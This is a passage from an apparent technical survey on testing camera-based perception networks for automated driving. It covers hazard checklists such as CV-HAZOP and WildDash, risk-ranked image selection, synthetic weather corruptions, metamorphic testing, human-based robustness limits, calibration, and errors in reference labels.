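A case is rare if it seldom occurs in the ODD, hard if the network tends to get it wrong, and dangerous if a wrong output could hurt someone. A hot-air balloon above a motorway is rare, but overlooking it endangers nobody. A pedestrian in dark clothes on an unlit road is common in November, yet the network may well miss that person, which could be fatal. A child standing in the lane in bright sunshine is probably easy to detect but still belongs in the test set, because missing the child would be one of the worst errors the network could make.

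Testers can measure how rare a case is by counting how often it occurs, without running the network. To measure how difficult it is, they have to run the network and compare its outputs with labels, and the result may change when the network is retrained. How dangerous the case is depends on where the object is and what the car is about to do.

*The Blind Spot of Adaptation* (2026) describes an automated way to measure rarity. A language model extracts the elements of each scene from written descriptions, and each element is scored by its inverse document frequency, a measure from text search. This is usually defined as log(N/n) for an element that occurs in n of N scenes. Among 100,000 scenes, a traffic light that appears in 20,000 scores 1.6, and a horse that appears in ten scores 9.2. An element mentioned only by mistake would also score high, so it makes sense that people checked the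 top-ranked scenes before 1,000 of them went into the benchmark.

*nuReasoning* (2026) assesses rarity and safety separately, using a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input. A clip counts as valuable only if the unusual element clearly changes what the recording car does, for instance by making it brake or swerve. This rule excludes the balloon, but also a near miss in which the driver didn't brake because they never noticed the cyclist. Neither method measures whether a particular perception network would fail.

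### A checklist of visual hazards

Counting works only for things already recorded. To think of hazards missing from the recordings, Zendel (2023) adapts the hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a method from the chemical industry, in *Test Data for Dependable Computer Vision Applications*. In a HAZOP, engineers divide a plant into parts, list the parameters of each part, and combine every parameter with guide words such as "no", "more" or "reverse". Combining "more" with "pressure", for example, prompts them to ask what happens if the pressure is too high.

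To build CV-HAZOP, a list of what can go wrong in computer vision (CV), Zendel and his co-authors treated seeing as a flow of information and divided it into seven parts: light sources, the medium (usually air), single objects, several objects together, the camera's optics, its electronics, and the algorithm. They described these parts with 52 parameters and combined each one with 17 guide words, which gave 884 combinations. Several experts independently wrote down what each combination could mean and what might go wrong. After a year, the list had 947 entries, more than the number of combinations because one combination can have several meanings.

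| Part | Parameter | Guide word | Hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light source | Intensity | More | Overexposure of lit objects |
| Medium | Particles | Faster | Blurred particles in front of the scene |
| Single object | Texture | No | A uniform surface without features to match |
| Several objects | Reflectance | Close | A large mirror image that looks like a real scene |
| Optics | Aperture | Where else | Reflections inside the lens that look like an object |
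| Electronics | Exposure | Less | Loss of detail in a dark image |

The list is generic, so its users have to adapt it to their task. For stereo vision, six experts kept 289 of the 947 entries. They then marked where these hazards occurred in three public datasets, and the group compared the errors of six stereo algorithms in the marked areas with their errors over whole images. In all 18 comparisons, the error rate in the marked areas was between 1.07 and 2.31 times the rate over whole images. Randomly placed boxes of the same size were about as easy as whole images. For one of the six algorithms, however, the difference was not statistically significant.

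This confirms that experts with the checklist can identify difficult places. They might have found the same places without it, since stereo vision specialists know that mirrors and blank walls cause trouble. The experiment could not test this because no group worked without the checklist.

A later study gives better evidence of what the checklist adds. The group reduced the checklist to 117 specific hazards for stereo vision and searched five families of datasets for them. They found usable examples of 48 hazards and no examples of 50, including a cracked lens, dried mud on one of the two cameras, and a rainbow in mist. More images did not help much. The KITTI driving datasets contained 14 of the hazards in 394 labelled image pairs, and Sintel, an animated film, contained 16 in 1,064 pairs.

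### From the checklist to WildDash

The group next used CV-HAZOP to build WildDash, a benchmark for segmenting street scenes, published in 2018. They had too few images to score each hazard separately, and often could not tell what caused an effect (blur can come from motion or poor focus). They therefore grouped the hazards into ten clusters: blur, unusual road coverings, lens distortion, a visible bonnet, occlusion, overexposure, underexposure, particles such as rain or fog, dirt or reflections on the windscreen, and unusual versions of familiar objects.

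From dashcam videos on YouTube, they picked about 1,800 frames and selected 70 for a public validation set and 141 for a hidden test set. For each frame, they rated every hazard as "none", "low" or "high". The effect of a hazard follows from the mean IoU (the segmentation score introduced earlier) in these three groups:

impact = 1 − min(IoU_low, IoU_high) / max(IoU_none, IoU_low)

The paper prints this formula with "none" and "high" swapped, but its results match the version given here. For overexposure, the scores were 32.2% without the hazard, 23.5% at low severity and 17.0% at high severity, so the impact is 1 − 17.0/32.2 = 0.47.

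A network trained on Cityscapes, which contains street scenes from Central Europe, scored 63.8% on Cityscapes images and 15.4% on WildDash. Training on 18,000 images from around the world raised the WildDash score to 29.8%. Much of the drop therefore came from unfamiliar places and cameras, not only from the hazards in WildDash.

In 2022, the group published WildDash 2, with 5,032 frames from more than 150 countries. It shows how unstable the first ranking of hazards was:

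| Hazard | Loss in WildDash | Loss in WildDash 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Overexposure | 47% | 16% |
| Underexposure | 34% | 28% |
| Blur | 17% | 23% |
| Windscreen | 12% | 29% |
| Unusual versions of objects | 9% | 12% (not significant) |
| Road covering | 8% | 47% |
| Particles | 3% | 30% |

The two columns come from different networks and different metrics, which may explain some of the changes. But the particle cluster went from almost harmless to one of the worst, and the researchers had already suspected that mixing fog and heavy rain with light snowfall had distorted their first result. With only 141 frames, some groups are so small that a few easy scenes can hide a hazard. Frames with snow on the road may also differ from the others in light, traffic and country, so even the second column doesn't isolate the effect of the snow.

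WildDash 2 also offers some evidence that rare cases and difficult cases are not the same. Dirt or reflections on the windscreen affected 37% of its frames and reduced the score by more than a quarter. Unusual vehicles and clothing appeared in only 6% of the frames, and their effect was too uncertain to distinguish from chance.

### Inputs that the network should reject

Zendel distinguishes between positive test cases, which the system should handle without trouble, border cases at the edge of its specification, and negative test cases beyond it. In a negative test, the system should mark the input as invalid. WildDash contains 15 negative test cases in addition to 141 ordinary test frames. They include an upside-down street, a close-up of a white wall, an anthill, an aquarium and a road scene built from toys. Several imitate real faults, such as noise from a bad camera connection or a black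 image with an error message.

Ordinary benchmarks reward guessing, because a network gains nothing by leaving an unrecognisable area blank but will sometimes be right if it labels the area "road". Many benchmarks also exclude areas without a valid class from the score, so a network can detect nonexistent objects there without penalty.

The correct label in a negative test is not always obvious, because an upside-down street, for example, still contains a road. WildDash therefore accepts either the label that a person would give or "invalid". A network that marked every image as invalid would get a perfect score on these tests, so the result is meaningful only alongside the score on ordinary images. The network trained on Cityscapes scored 7.2% on the negative tests, and the one trained on worldwide images scored 27.4%. The second network's confidence was clearly lower on altered and unrelated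 images, which suggests that a confidence threshold could detect some of them.

### Searching large collections

Searching videos by hand is slow, so the group trained a classifier for each hazard in WildDash 2 to select promising frames. This reduced the search effort about tenfold for six of the ten hazards.

In the published counts for 1,061 held-back frames, overexposure affected 154. The classifier flagged 116 frames as overexposed, 104 of them (90%) correctly, and missed the other 50 affected frames. Particles affected 77 frames, but the classifier flagged 247, only 66 of them (27%) correctly.

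In a fleet's raw recordings, a smaller share of the flagged frames would show a hazard, because hazards are rarer there. If one frame in 1,000 were overexposed and the classifier made errors at the same rates, only about one in 20 flagged frames would be overexposed. Checking flagged frames would still find overexposed ones almost 50 times as often as picking frames at random, but the classifier would miss a third of the overexposed frames, as before.

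Such a classifier needs labelled examples of the hazard it detects. Newer tools accept a description in ordinary language, so a tester can search for "a horse on the road" without training a classifier. *SMc2f* (2026) describes a rapid shift from hand-written database queries to this approach. The leading academic benchmark for this kind of search consists of 1,000 drives of 15 seconds each.

*SearchAD* (2026) tests how well image search finds rare things. It combines over 423,000 frames from 11 driving datasets, in which people drew more than 513,000 boxes around examples of 90 rare categories. Models that directly link image regions with language did best without extra training, and fine-tuning improved the results significantly. Overall search performance was still unsatisfactory, according to the paper.

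A search model can return only what it recognises. It will probably find a wheelchair user in sunshine sooner than one half hidden in fog, so the test set would contain only easy examples of the rare category. In SearchAD, researchers can count the images a search missed because people labelled them. A fleet archive has no labels, so its owner would have to check a random sample of the rejected frames to estimate how many relevant ones the search missed.

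### Letting the failures guide the search

Defect-based testing starts from kinds of error, whereas the methods described so far look for difficult conditions without using the errors of the network under test. In conventional software, testers choose inputs that are likely to trigger recurring defects such as division by zero. Sahu and Carlan (2024), in *Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components*, apply this idea to neural networks.

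The tester picks a measure of data quality, such as pairwise coverage, and identifies the type of defect it can reveal. If the test set falls short of the target value, the tester adds data and runs the network again. If the network then scores lower, the new data have exposed a weakness. The tester repeats this with other measures, since each one reveals different defects.

In one case study, Sahu and Carlan added artificial snow to images of stop signs, and the share of signs that a recognition network missed rose from 3.3% to 32.6%. In the other, they studied a network that segments railway tracks. Its test set covered 712 of 714 pairs of labels, but the weather labels included only sun, rain and cloud. When they added artificial fog to the images, the network's mean IoU fell from 57.7% to 43.9%.

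A falling score alone is a risky criterion, though. Random noise reduced the railway network's mean IoU to about 5%, so the noisy images would count as excellent test data even if no real camera produces such noise. Sahu and Carlan accept that testers should check whether artificial defects can occur in the ODD. All their additional images were altered copies of existing ones, so the experiments don't show how well either network performs in real snow or fog.

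Automatic slice discovery finds groups of test images on which the network fails unusually often. A program describes every image by attributes such as lighting or clothing, then checks the error rate for different combinations of them. HiBug2, a tool from 2025, does this with visual attributes chosen for the task. The tester doesn't have to guess in advance that the network often fails on people with umbrellas, as long as "umbrella" is among the attributes.

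With so many combinations, some will look bad by chance. Suppose a network misses 10% of pedestrians under all conditions, and a test set has ten pedestrians for each of the 321 pairs of values in the pedestrian model described earlier. The chance of missing at least three out of ten is 7%, so more than 20 pairs would show a miss rate of 30% or higher even though the network is no weaker on them. A tester should confirm a suspected weakness on new images before anyone collects training data for it.

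### Ranking images by risk

*Do Not Forget the Obvious RISC* (Hüger, 2026) proposes a protocol, Risk-Informed Slice Coverage, for deciding which images to examine first when time is short. Neither a hazard checklist nor slice discovery determines this order. In the protocol, engineers turn safety concerns into named slices, write simple rules that tag images with them, rank the images by risk, and test the network on the highest-ranked ones. They then report the results and the slices that had too little data.

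Each slice i gets a weight:

w_i ∝ severity_i × exposure_i × overreliance_i / detectability_i

Severity and exposure are the two usual factors of risk. Overreliance is the danger that good average results lead people to trust the network too much. Detectability is in the denominator, so conditions in which the network has difficulty count for more. The risk score of an image x is then:

r(x) = Σ w_i · z_i(x) + λ · u(x)

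Here z_i(x) is 1 if the image belongs to slice i and 0 otherwise. The optional term u(x), weighted by λ, adds points for signs of uncertainty or poor image quality.

Hüger tried the protocol on 1,000 front-camera frames from the Zenseact Open Dataset. A language model suggested slices, and he kept six that simple signals could identify: pedestrians near vehicles (weight 0.23), night (0.19), small or distant pedestrians (0.15), glare (0.11), crowds (0.08) and motion blur (0.05). These weights are engineering judgements and were not learned from data. A frame with small pedestrians in a crowd near a vehicle scores 0.15 + 0.08 + 0.23 = 0.46, the highest score in the experiment.

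He then selected 200 frames in three ways: at random, by simple hand-written rules, and by highest risk score. He ran YOLOv8n, the smallest version of a widely used detector, on each selection and counted a pedestrian as found if the IoU was at least 0.5. The main metric is the critical failure discovery rate, the share of selected frames that belong to at least one risk slice and contain at least one missed pedestrian.

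| | All 1,000 frames | Random | Simple rules | Risk ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical failure discovery rate | – | 34.0% | 35.0% | 98.5% |
| Pedestrians missed | – | 95.5% | 94.7% | 87.3% |
| Frames with pedestrians near vehicles | 12.2% | 15.0% | 12.0% | 61.0% |
| Frames with small or distant pedestrians | 24.9% | 23.5% | 23.0% | 83.0% |
| Frames with crowds | 2.6% | 2.0% | 3.5% | 12.5% |
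| Frames with motion blur | 10.0% | 9.5% | 11.5% | 10.5% |
| Night frames | 0.2% | 0.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Frames with glare | 0.3% | 0.5% | 1.5% | 0.0% |

Most of the increase from 34.0% to 98.5% probably comes from excluding frames that could never count as critical failures. Of the 1,000 frames, 634 had a risk score of zero and so belonged to no slice, which ruled them out. Random selection could therefore reach only 36.6% on average, even if the detector missed someone in every frame. It reached 34.0%, so about 93% of the frames that could count did. Picking 200 frames at random from the 366 inside a slice would have given roughly the same 93% without any weights, so the ranking itself probably adds only five or six percentage points.

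The detector was also too weak for a meaningful comparison. It missed more than 95% of the pedestrians in the random set, probably in part because distant pedestrians nearly vanish when the images are shrunk to the detector's input size of 640 pixels. A frame in a slice counts if the detector misses even one pedestrian, so almost any such frame with several people would count. A better detector would make fewer errors, so the tester's choice of frames would matter more.

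The risk-ranked set had a lower share of missed pedestrians than the random set. Hüger explains that the ranking favoured frames in which the detector had found at least one person. It did so because three of the six slices he used to tag images (people near vehicles, small pedestrians and crowds) depend on the detector's own output. If the detector misses everyone in a sharp daytime image, the frame gets none of these tags and a risk score of zero, although this may be the most dangerous kind of failure. Tags from a second, stronger detector or from human labels would reduce the problem.

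The ranking also did poorly on rare conditions. The pool contained only two night frames, so night stayed at 1% even though the ranking selected both. The ranking selected none of the three frames with glare, while the simple rules selected all three. At least 249 frames had a small pedestrian and therefore scored 0.15 or more, so a frame with only glare, at 0.11, could not reach the top 200. Hüger had given glare a low weight because it was infrequent in these 1,000 frames. A method meant to find neglected risks should do the opposite, because this weighting lowers the priority of conditions that are missing from the data.

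He presents the experiment as a proof of concept and suggests fixed quotas for each slice, along with random samples as a control. Quotas would have kept the glare frames. The reporting rule is useful even without the ranking, because it requires a team to state that its night-driving result rests on two images. As with results from any hand-picked set, the 87.3% is not an estimate of the miss rate on the road.

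### Conditions that nobody has listed or recorded

All these methods must start from a list, a recording or a known failure. Zendel accepts that test data can never completely match the open world. A language model can extend the list, as in Hüger's experiment, but he uses it to recall obvious risks, and it is less likely to suggest a vehicle that nobody has built yet. Image generators can produce pictures of a condition that nobody has recorded, but only after someone has thought of it.

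Sahu and Carlan propose a final safeguard, runtime monitors, which check each input while the system operates and reject those that look unfamiliar. In the stop-sign experiment, a monitor based on neuron activations reduced the error rate on snow images from 32.6% to 7.9%, counting only the images it did not reject. For images altered by an attack, the rate fell only from 25.8% to about 22.5%. A monitor that works for one unforeseen condition may therefore do little for another. A monitor can also achieve a low error rate by rejecting most images, so testers need to know the share it rejects.

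A team that logs unusual events can estimate the chance that the next one will be of a new kind. A standard method, the Good–Turing estimate, divides the number of kinds seen exactly once by the total number of events. If a fleet logs 5,000 unusual events, and 50 of them are the only example of their kind, the chance is about 1%. The estimate assumes that the events are independent and that the roads stay the same. It also depends on how finely the team divides events into kinds, and it leaves out every event that neither the driver nor the software noticed. It is still an open question how to turn even a very low estimate into a claim about safety, because the estimate does not measure how dangerous a new kind of event would be.

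## What can altered images show about robustness?

A team that has no recordings of fog can add fog to recordings it already has. Researchers call such an alteration a corruption, and they call a network robust if its outputs stay correct as the alteration gets stronger. This approach requires little new labeling because the scene doesn't change, so the original labels usually still apply. It can also isolate the cause of an error, which recorded test sets rarely allow. If a detector finds a cyclist in a clear image and misses her in a hazy copy, the haze must have caused the miss.

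### Turning one recording into many tests

Most alterations are simple calculations on pixel values. For noise, a program adds a small random number to every pixel, and for blur it averages each pixel with its neighbours. Fog is harder because it hides distant objects more than close ones. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes how researchers used the Koschmieder model, a formula from atmospheric optics, to produce a foggy version of Cityscapes:

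new value = t · (old value) + (1 − t) · (brightness of the fog), with t = e^(−βd)

Here d is the distance to the object in metres and β is the density of the fog. Suppose β is 0.02, which corresponds to a visibility of about 150 metres, and the fog has a brightness of 200 on a scale from 0 to 255. A dark coat with a brightness of 50 then appears as 77 at 10 metres and 180 at 100 metres, where it hardly stands out from the fog.

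A widely used collection contains 15 types of image alteration, including several kinds of noise and blur, snow, frost, fog, brightness, contrast and JPEG compression. Each type has five severity levels, so 500 recorded images become 500 × 15 × 5 = 37,500 test images. These still show only 500 scenes, and any error in an original image's labels carries over to all 75 altered copies.

Testers usually plot the network's performance against severity. A single average can hide a sharp drop. Suppose one detector has a recall of 88%, 85%, 80%, 72% and 65% at the five severity levels, and another has 90%, 90%, 90%, 88% and 32%. Both average 78%, but the second misses most objects at the highest level. *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues, 2025) therefore also reports the worst score across all 15 alterations. Its tests used only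 level 3, because earlier work had found level 1 too weak and level 5 too strong.

Severity levels are also hard to compare between images. A blur filter 15 pixels wide wipes out a traffic light that is 8 pixels wide but barely affects a nearby lorry. *CrowdCC* (2026), a benchmark for counting people in crowds, therefore scales alterations to the typical distance between heads in each image.

### Checking outputs without new labels

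Metamorphic testing uses a known change to the input that implies a known relation between the outputs. The tester compares the network's output on the altered image with its output on the original, so neither image needs a label. For an alteration T, the requirement is:

f(T(x)) ≈ T′(f(x))

Here f(x) is the network's output for image x, and T′ is the change the output should undergo. The relation is an invariance if the output should stay the same, and an equivariance if it should change along with the input.

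Adding haze is one way to test invariance. Suppose a detector draws a box 40 pixels wide and 100 high around a pedestrian. In the hazy copy, it draws a box of the same size 3 pixels further to the right. The boxes overlap on 3,700 pixels and together cover 4,300, so their IoU is 0.86. With a tolerance of 0.7, the detector passes. If the box shifted by 10 pixels, the IoU would be 0.6, as in the earlier example, and the detector would fail.

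To check an equivariance, the tester might cut a traffic light out of an image, fill the gap, and paste the light back 20 pixels to the right. If the network's original box ran from x = 601 to x = 621, the expected box runs from 621 to 641. A box from 622 to 642 has an IoU of 0.90 with the expected one and passes. If the network still draws its box at the old position, the IoU is zero. Hu, Salay and colleagues point out in *Towards Requirements Specification for Machine-learned Perception Based on Human Performance* that one output can combine an equivariance with an invariance, because the box must move while its size and class stay the same.

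The tolerance is necessary because boxes drift slightly even when nothing important has changed. *Generating Realistic Test Scenes for V2X Communication Systems* (2025) notes that requiring exact equality would produce many false alarms. But a fixed IoU threshold is stricter for small objects. The 3-pixel drift that gave an IoU of 0.86 for the pedestrian gives 5/11, or 0.45, for a box 8 pixels wide. *A Digital Twin Framework for Metamorphic Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) sets separate tolerances for the path and the detected objects, and adds a threshold for the network's uncertainty.

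In one example from Hu and colleagues, noise too faint for people to see made the detector YOLOv4 mistake a sign for a traffic light. The noise also made the network detect a car it had missed in the original image. This second change also violates the invariance, even though it improved the output. A violation proves that at least one of the two outputs is wrong but, as Ahuja and colleagues note, it doesn't show which, and both may be. It is more dangerous if the network misses a pedestrian in both images, because the outputs then agree and the test passes.

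### Twelve alterations for traffic lights

Testers can avoid that blind spot by altering labelled images and changing the labels to match. *TigAug* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) does this for traffic lights with twelve alterations. Seven imitate weather or camera effects, and the other five recolour, move, add, rotate or rescale the lights. When the program turns a red light green, it also flips the light upside down so that the red bulb stays at the top.

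Four detectors were trained on each of two public datasets. Altering the images reduced their mean average precision by 39.8% on average. For YOLOv5 on images from California, it fell from 0.615 to 0.422. Fog reduced mean average precision by 50.3%, motion blur by 63.5%, and rotation, which turns vertical lights into horizontal ones, by 63.9%. Making the lights smaller reduced it by only 17.1%.

Retraining with some of the altered images raised the average score on altered test images by 67.5% and left the score on unaltered ones about the same. However, the test images had the same artificial fog and blur as the new training images. The gain shows that the detectors learned to handle these particular effects, but real fog may look different.

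Two graduate students, with a third helping to settle disagreements, also inspected the altered Californian images and judged 27.9% of them unnatural. The share was below 10% for rain, exposure, motion blur and rescaling, but between 32% and 56% for the other alterations. The original detectors lost less precision when the unnatural images were removed, so those images accounted for part of the measured weakness.

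### Limits based on human eyesight

The main objection to altered images is that a wrong output proves little if the image is physically impossible or so degraded that people can't read it either. Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022) answer the part about unreadable images in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* by measuring how much change people tolerate.

They chose eight alterations that correspond to hazards in CV-HAZOP, the checklist described earlier. To compare noise with blur or frost, they needed a common scale, so they used visual information fidelity (VIF), a measure of how much of an image's visible information survives an alteration:

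visual change = 1 − VIF

The measure of visual change is 0 if the alteration is invisible or improves the image. About 2,000 people saw images for 200 milliseconds each and decided whether they showed a car. For every alteration, five people judged each image in 1,000 pairs of an original and an altered image. The limit is the amount of visual change at which people's accuracy dropped significantly. For photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of everyday images, the limit was 0.48 for random colour changes, 0.77 for contrast, 0.84 for frost and 0.98 for defocus blur.

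Within the limit, the network must therefore be at least as accurate on altered images as on the originals. A second version of the requirement, which can be checked without labels, is only that the network's answers stay the same as often as they do under minimal changes.

To pass with 95% confidence, a network's estimated drop in accuracy plus 1.645 standard deviations must not exceed zero. A network with exactly equal accuracy on altered and original images would therefore fail about 95% of the time. When noise was added to the images, the accuracy of ResNet50, a common image classifier, fell by an estimated 0.45 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 0.61. The drop plus 1.645 standard deviations is 1.45 points, so the network failed, although the data are also compatible with no drop. A rule that allowed a small loss, say one point, would be easier to justify.

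The limits hold only for similar images. For the tiny pictures in CIFAR-10, the limit for frost was 0.61 instead of 0.84, so a car maker would have to repeat the experiment with its own camera images. Recognising a car in a photograph is also much easier than spotting a pedestrian at the edge of an unlit road. Still, unlike the five standard levels, human limits give testers a reason to stop at a certain strength. *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance* (2024) covers the whole range of visual change and finds a larger gap between people and networks than earlier tests found, especially for blur.

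Limiting alterations to images that people can still recognise does not exclude impossible scenes. People can recognise a car in an image that combines heavy rain, a dry road and sharp shadows, but no camera will record that scene. Images beyond this limit still matter for safety, because a driver who can't see the road is expected to slow down. For those images, a sensible test would check whether the network reports high uncertainty.

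### Several alterations at once

In real driving, effects that degrade an image usually occur together. At night in the rain, a car's camera produces images that are dark, noisy and blurred, and a network that handles each effect separately may fail when they are combined. Testing every combination of three alterations at six levels each (including no alteration) requires 6³ = 216 runs over the whole test set.

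*TestifAI* (Arif, Hartung and colleagues, 2026) measures robustness for only some of these combinations and predicts it for the rest. The robustness score is the share of inputs on which the network is still correct. Of the 216 combinations, one has no alteration, 15 have one, 75 have two and 125 have all three. The program measures the 91 with at most two alterations, then uses the results to train a random forest, a prediction method that averages many decision trees, to estimate the scores for the other 125. It stops a measurement early once the score has settled.

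Multiplying the individual scores would be simpler. If a network scores 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 under three separate alterations, the paper's rule for independent effects predicts 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.504 for all three together. But this rule counts the network's errors on unaltered images once for each alteration. If a detector is right on 82.2% of unaltered images and is no less accurate under any alteration, the rule would still predict 0.822³, or 55.5%, for three alterations. Dividing each score by the unaltered score first would correct this. The random forest avoids the problem because it learns from the measured combinations.

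Arif and colleagues tried the method on five tasks:

| Task | Accuracy on unaltered inputs | Alterations | Reduction in network runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 98.4% | Brightness, zoom, motion blur, shear | 73% |
| Small photographs | 94.7% | Noise, brightness, JPEG compression, contrast | 62% |
| Objects in driving images (YOLOv11) | 82.2% | Shift, scale, contrast, brightness | 73% |
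| German traffic signs | 97.6% | Darkening, codec errors, blur, exposure | 83% |
| Pairs of questions in text | 91.2% | Synonyms, typos, contractions, punctuation | 58% |

The reductions apply to tests with the first three alterations in each row. More than 90% of the predicted scores were within 0.1 of the measured ones, though this count includes the combinations used for training. Arif and colleagues report an error of less than 7% for groups of combinations. However, the error reached 0.109 for one of the tasks in the group where all three alterations had level 3 or higher, which is where a safety engineer most needs reliable predictions. Predictions were also less accurate for digits and traffic signs than for the other tasks. Arif and colleagues recommend measuring some three-way combinations if a team suspects that the effects interact.

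The driving task used 1,000 images and no weather effects, and it scored each output only as right or wrong. It therefore provides little evidence about pedestrians in rain. The group also tried to filter out implausible images with a statistical measure of how far altered images differ from the originals. For the driving images, low values generally corresponded to plausible images. But two sets of altered small photographs could have the same value even though people could recognise the object in only one set.

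### Searching for the worst case

Weather alterations follow a fixed procedure, whereas adversarial alterations are tailored to the network being tested. The tester sets a limit, for example that no pixel value may change by more than 8 on a scale from 0 to 255, and an optimisation procedure searches within that limit for the change that most increases the network's error. The result is the share of images for which the search found a harmful change. Failing to find one is only weak evidence of robustness, because a better search might succeed. Formal verification can sometimes prove that no harmful change exists, but only for particular images and within the chosen limit.

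Robustness to adversarial changes and robustness to weather are different properties. In the fog example, the distant coat changed from 50 to 180, about 16 times the adversarial limit of 8. A network can resist every change within that limit and still miss the pedestrian in fog, or handle fog well and fail on a faint pattern that would never arise by chance.

Abrecht and colleagues warn that adversarial training, in which developers add worst-case altered images to the training data, may lower performance on normal images or reduce robustness to some corruptions. One plausible explanation is that this training makes a network ignore faint patterns. That helps against an attacker, but in fog a faint pattern may be the only visible sign of a distant pedestrian. A team should therefore report robustness to attacks and robustness to corruptions separately, because an average would be misleading.

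### Do confidence scores fall when the image gets worse?

If a network can't see well, the vehicle can still slow down or rely on other sensors, provided that the network's confidence scores reflect the problem. A network is well calibrated if, for example, 80% of the boxes with a confidence of 0.8 are correct. To measure the expected calibration error (ECE), testers sort the boxes into groups by confidence and compare each group's average confidence with the share of correct boxes:

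ECE = Σ (boxes in group / all boxes) · |share correct − average confidence|

Suppose a detector outputs 1,000 boxes on clear images. Of these, 600 have an average confidence of 0.95 and 92% are correct, while the other 400 have an average confidence of 0.60 and 55% are correct. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.03 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.038. On hazy copies, the detector outputs only 600 boxes, 300 in each group, with the same average confidences. If 80% of the high-confidence group and 40% of the low-confidence group are correct, the ECE rises to 0.5 × 0.15 + 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.175. The share of correct boxes drops from 77% to 60%, but the average confidence drops only from 0.81 to 0.78.

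Abrecht and colleagues describe poor calibration as a known weakness of neural networks. It is common unless developers correct the networks' scores, and it gets worse on data unlike the training data. They give no figures for how fast calibration worsens with fog or blur, so a team should measure both the expected calibration error (ECE) and recall at every severity level. Recall is needed because the ECE covers only the boxes the detector outputs. A detector that misses most pedestrians in fog can still have a low ECE on the few it finds.

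*Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* investigates whether a separate confidence threshold for each kind of weather can recover some of the lost recall, and how many more false detections this causes. This can work only if the network still produces a low-confidence box for the pedestrian and the vehicle recognises the weather correctly.

### Does artificial weather predict real weather?

Agnihotri and colleagues tested this by measuring the mean IoU of many segmentation networks trained on Cityscapes, both on artificially altered Cityscapes images and on ACDC, a dataset of street scenes recorded at night and in rain, snow and fog. They calculated the linear correlation between the two scores across the networks. A correlation of 1 means that the scores lie on a rising straight line.

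| Artificial alteration | Recorded condition | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all 15 | All of ACDC | 0.759 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 |

The group concludes that artificially altered images are a reliable substitute for recorded ones when comparing networks overall, though not for every condition. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025) makes the same comparison and also argues that researchers don't need to record real images of these conditions.

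That conclusion goes too far for safety testing. Correlation shows whether the networks that do better on artificial snow also do better on real snow, but not how well any of them does. If every network lost 10 points in artificial snow and 30 in real snow, the correlation could still be perfect. Some of the overall correlation may also arise because better networks tend to score higher on everything. One could check this by measuring how well the scores on unaltered images predict the ACDC scores.

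The value for night may be low because the standard brightness alteration makes images brighter, not darker. The value for fog may be low because the standard fog alteration lays a cloudy pattern over the image without regard to distance, unlike the Koschmieder model. The result for snow is more surprising, because artificial snow had the highest correlation even though it looks quite different from real snow to a person. An alteration that looks realistic may therefore not be the best predictor of performance. The comparison leaves out sensor faults such as a cracked lens.

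Recorded test sets are often small, and one public collection of foggy driving scenes has only 101 images. They also differ from the clear images in more than the weather. *AegisBench* (2026), which tests the detection of people from the air, proposes daytime images of the same scenes as a control, to separate the effect of darkness from that of an unfamiliar place or camera. Its artificial low-light images reduced recall to zero, but they combined less light, more noise and a blue tint, so it is unclear which of these caused the failure.

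How strong an alteration should be is even less settled than which type to use. *CrowdCC* adjusts its artificial rain and snow until selected image statistics fall between the 10th and 90th percentiles of those in real bad-weather photographs. This prevents extreme settings but, as the paper states, doesn't show that networks would rank the same way in real weather.

Researchers do not yet know which alterations, at which strengths, predict how a network behaves on real roads. To find out for fog, a team could drive the same route on clear and foggy days, measure the visibility, and add artificial fog of equal density to the clear recordings. If several detectors missed similar shares of pedestrians in real and artificial fog at each visibility, each severity level of artificial fog could be matched to a real visibility in metres. Without such a comparison, a sharp drop in a network's score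 on altered images is a good reason to record real fog, but a high score is weak evidence that the network can handle it.

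## How is the correct answer for a test image established?

Most of the error rates described so far depend on labels, which can be wrong. A simple rule can check whether a list of numbers is sorted, but not whether a list of pedestrians in a photograph is complete. A program that checked for completeness would have to find every pedestrian itself, and it could then replace the network. Software testers call this difficulty the oracle problem.

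Testers can check metamorphic relations without labels, but these checks can't show which of two outputs is right. To determine that, testers need reference data, a second description of the scene that they treat as correct, and a matching rule to compare it with the network's output. Errors in the reference data and the choice of matching rule both change the measured miss rate.

### Where reference data come from

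A good reference makes fewer errors than the network, and different ones. If both overlook a cyclist, the test records no error.

| Source | Typical error | Does the network share it? |
|---|---|---|
| People who label images | They leave out small, half-hidden or crowded objects | Partly, because networks also find these objects hard |
| Lidar on the recording vehicle | Boxes around fast objects are in the wrong place | Probably, if its training labels have the same flaw |
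| Separate sensor, such as a camera drone | Its position and clock don't quite match the vehicle's | Mostly not |
| Offline algorithm that also uses later frames | It misses distant, sitting or heavily hidden people | Often |
| Large vision model | It misses many small objects | Often |
| Simulator | The labels are exact, but the images may be unrealistic | No |

Some objects have no single correct label because people disagree about what they are, for example whether a dark shape is a person. Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026), in *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, therefore asked at least 11 people about each object and recorded the number of votes for each class, called a soft label. Eleven answers can still misrepresent what most annotators would say. If 60% of all annotators would call a shape a pedestrian, a majority of 11 randomly chosen ones would reject that label about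 a quarter of the time.

Lidar measures distances precisely, but a rotating lidar takes about 100 milliseconds to scan its surroundings, and a car at 30 metres per second moves 3 metres in that time. All boxes from one scan carry the same time stamp, although the laser hit each object at a different moment. In *Correcting and Quantifying Systematic Errors in 3D Box Annotations for Autonomous Driving*, Justo Miro, af Klinteberg and colleagues (2026) found boxes up to 2.5 metres from where the object had been at the time stamp, in data that included the public datasets Argoverse 2 and MAN TruckScenes. To correct the boxes, they estimated each object's speed, turning rate and acceleration from several frames and moved the lidar points to where they would have been at the time stamp. The errors changed benchmark scores by more than a new method typically gains over its predecessor.

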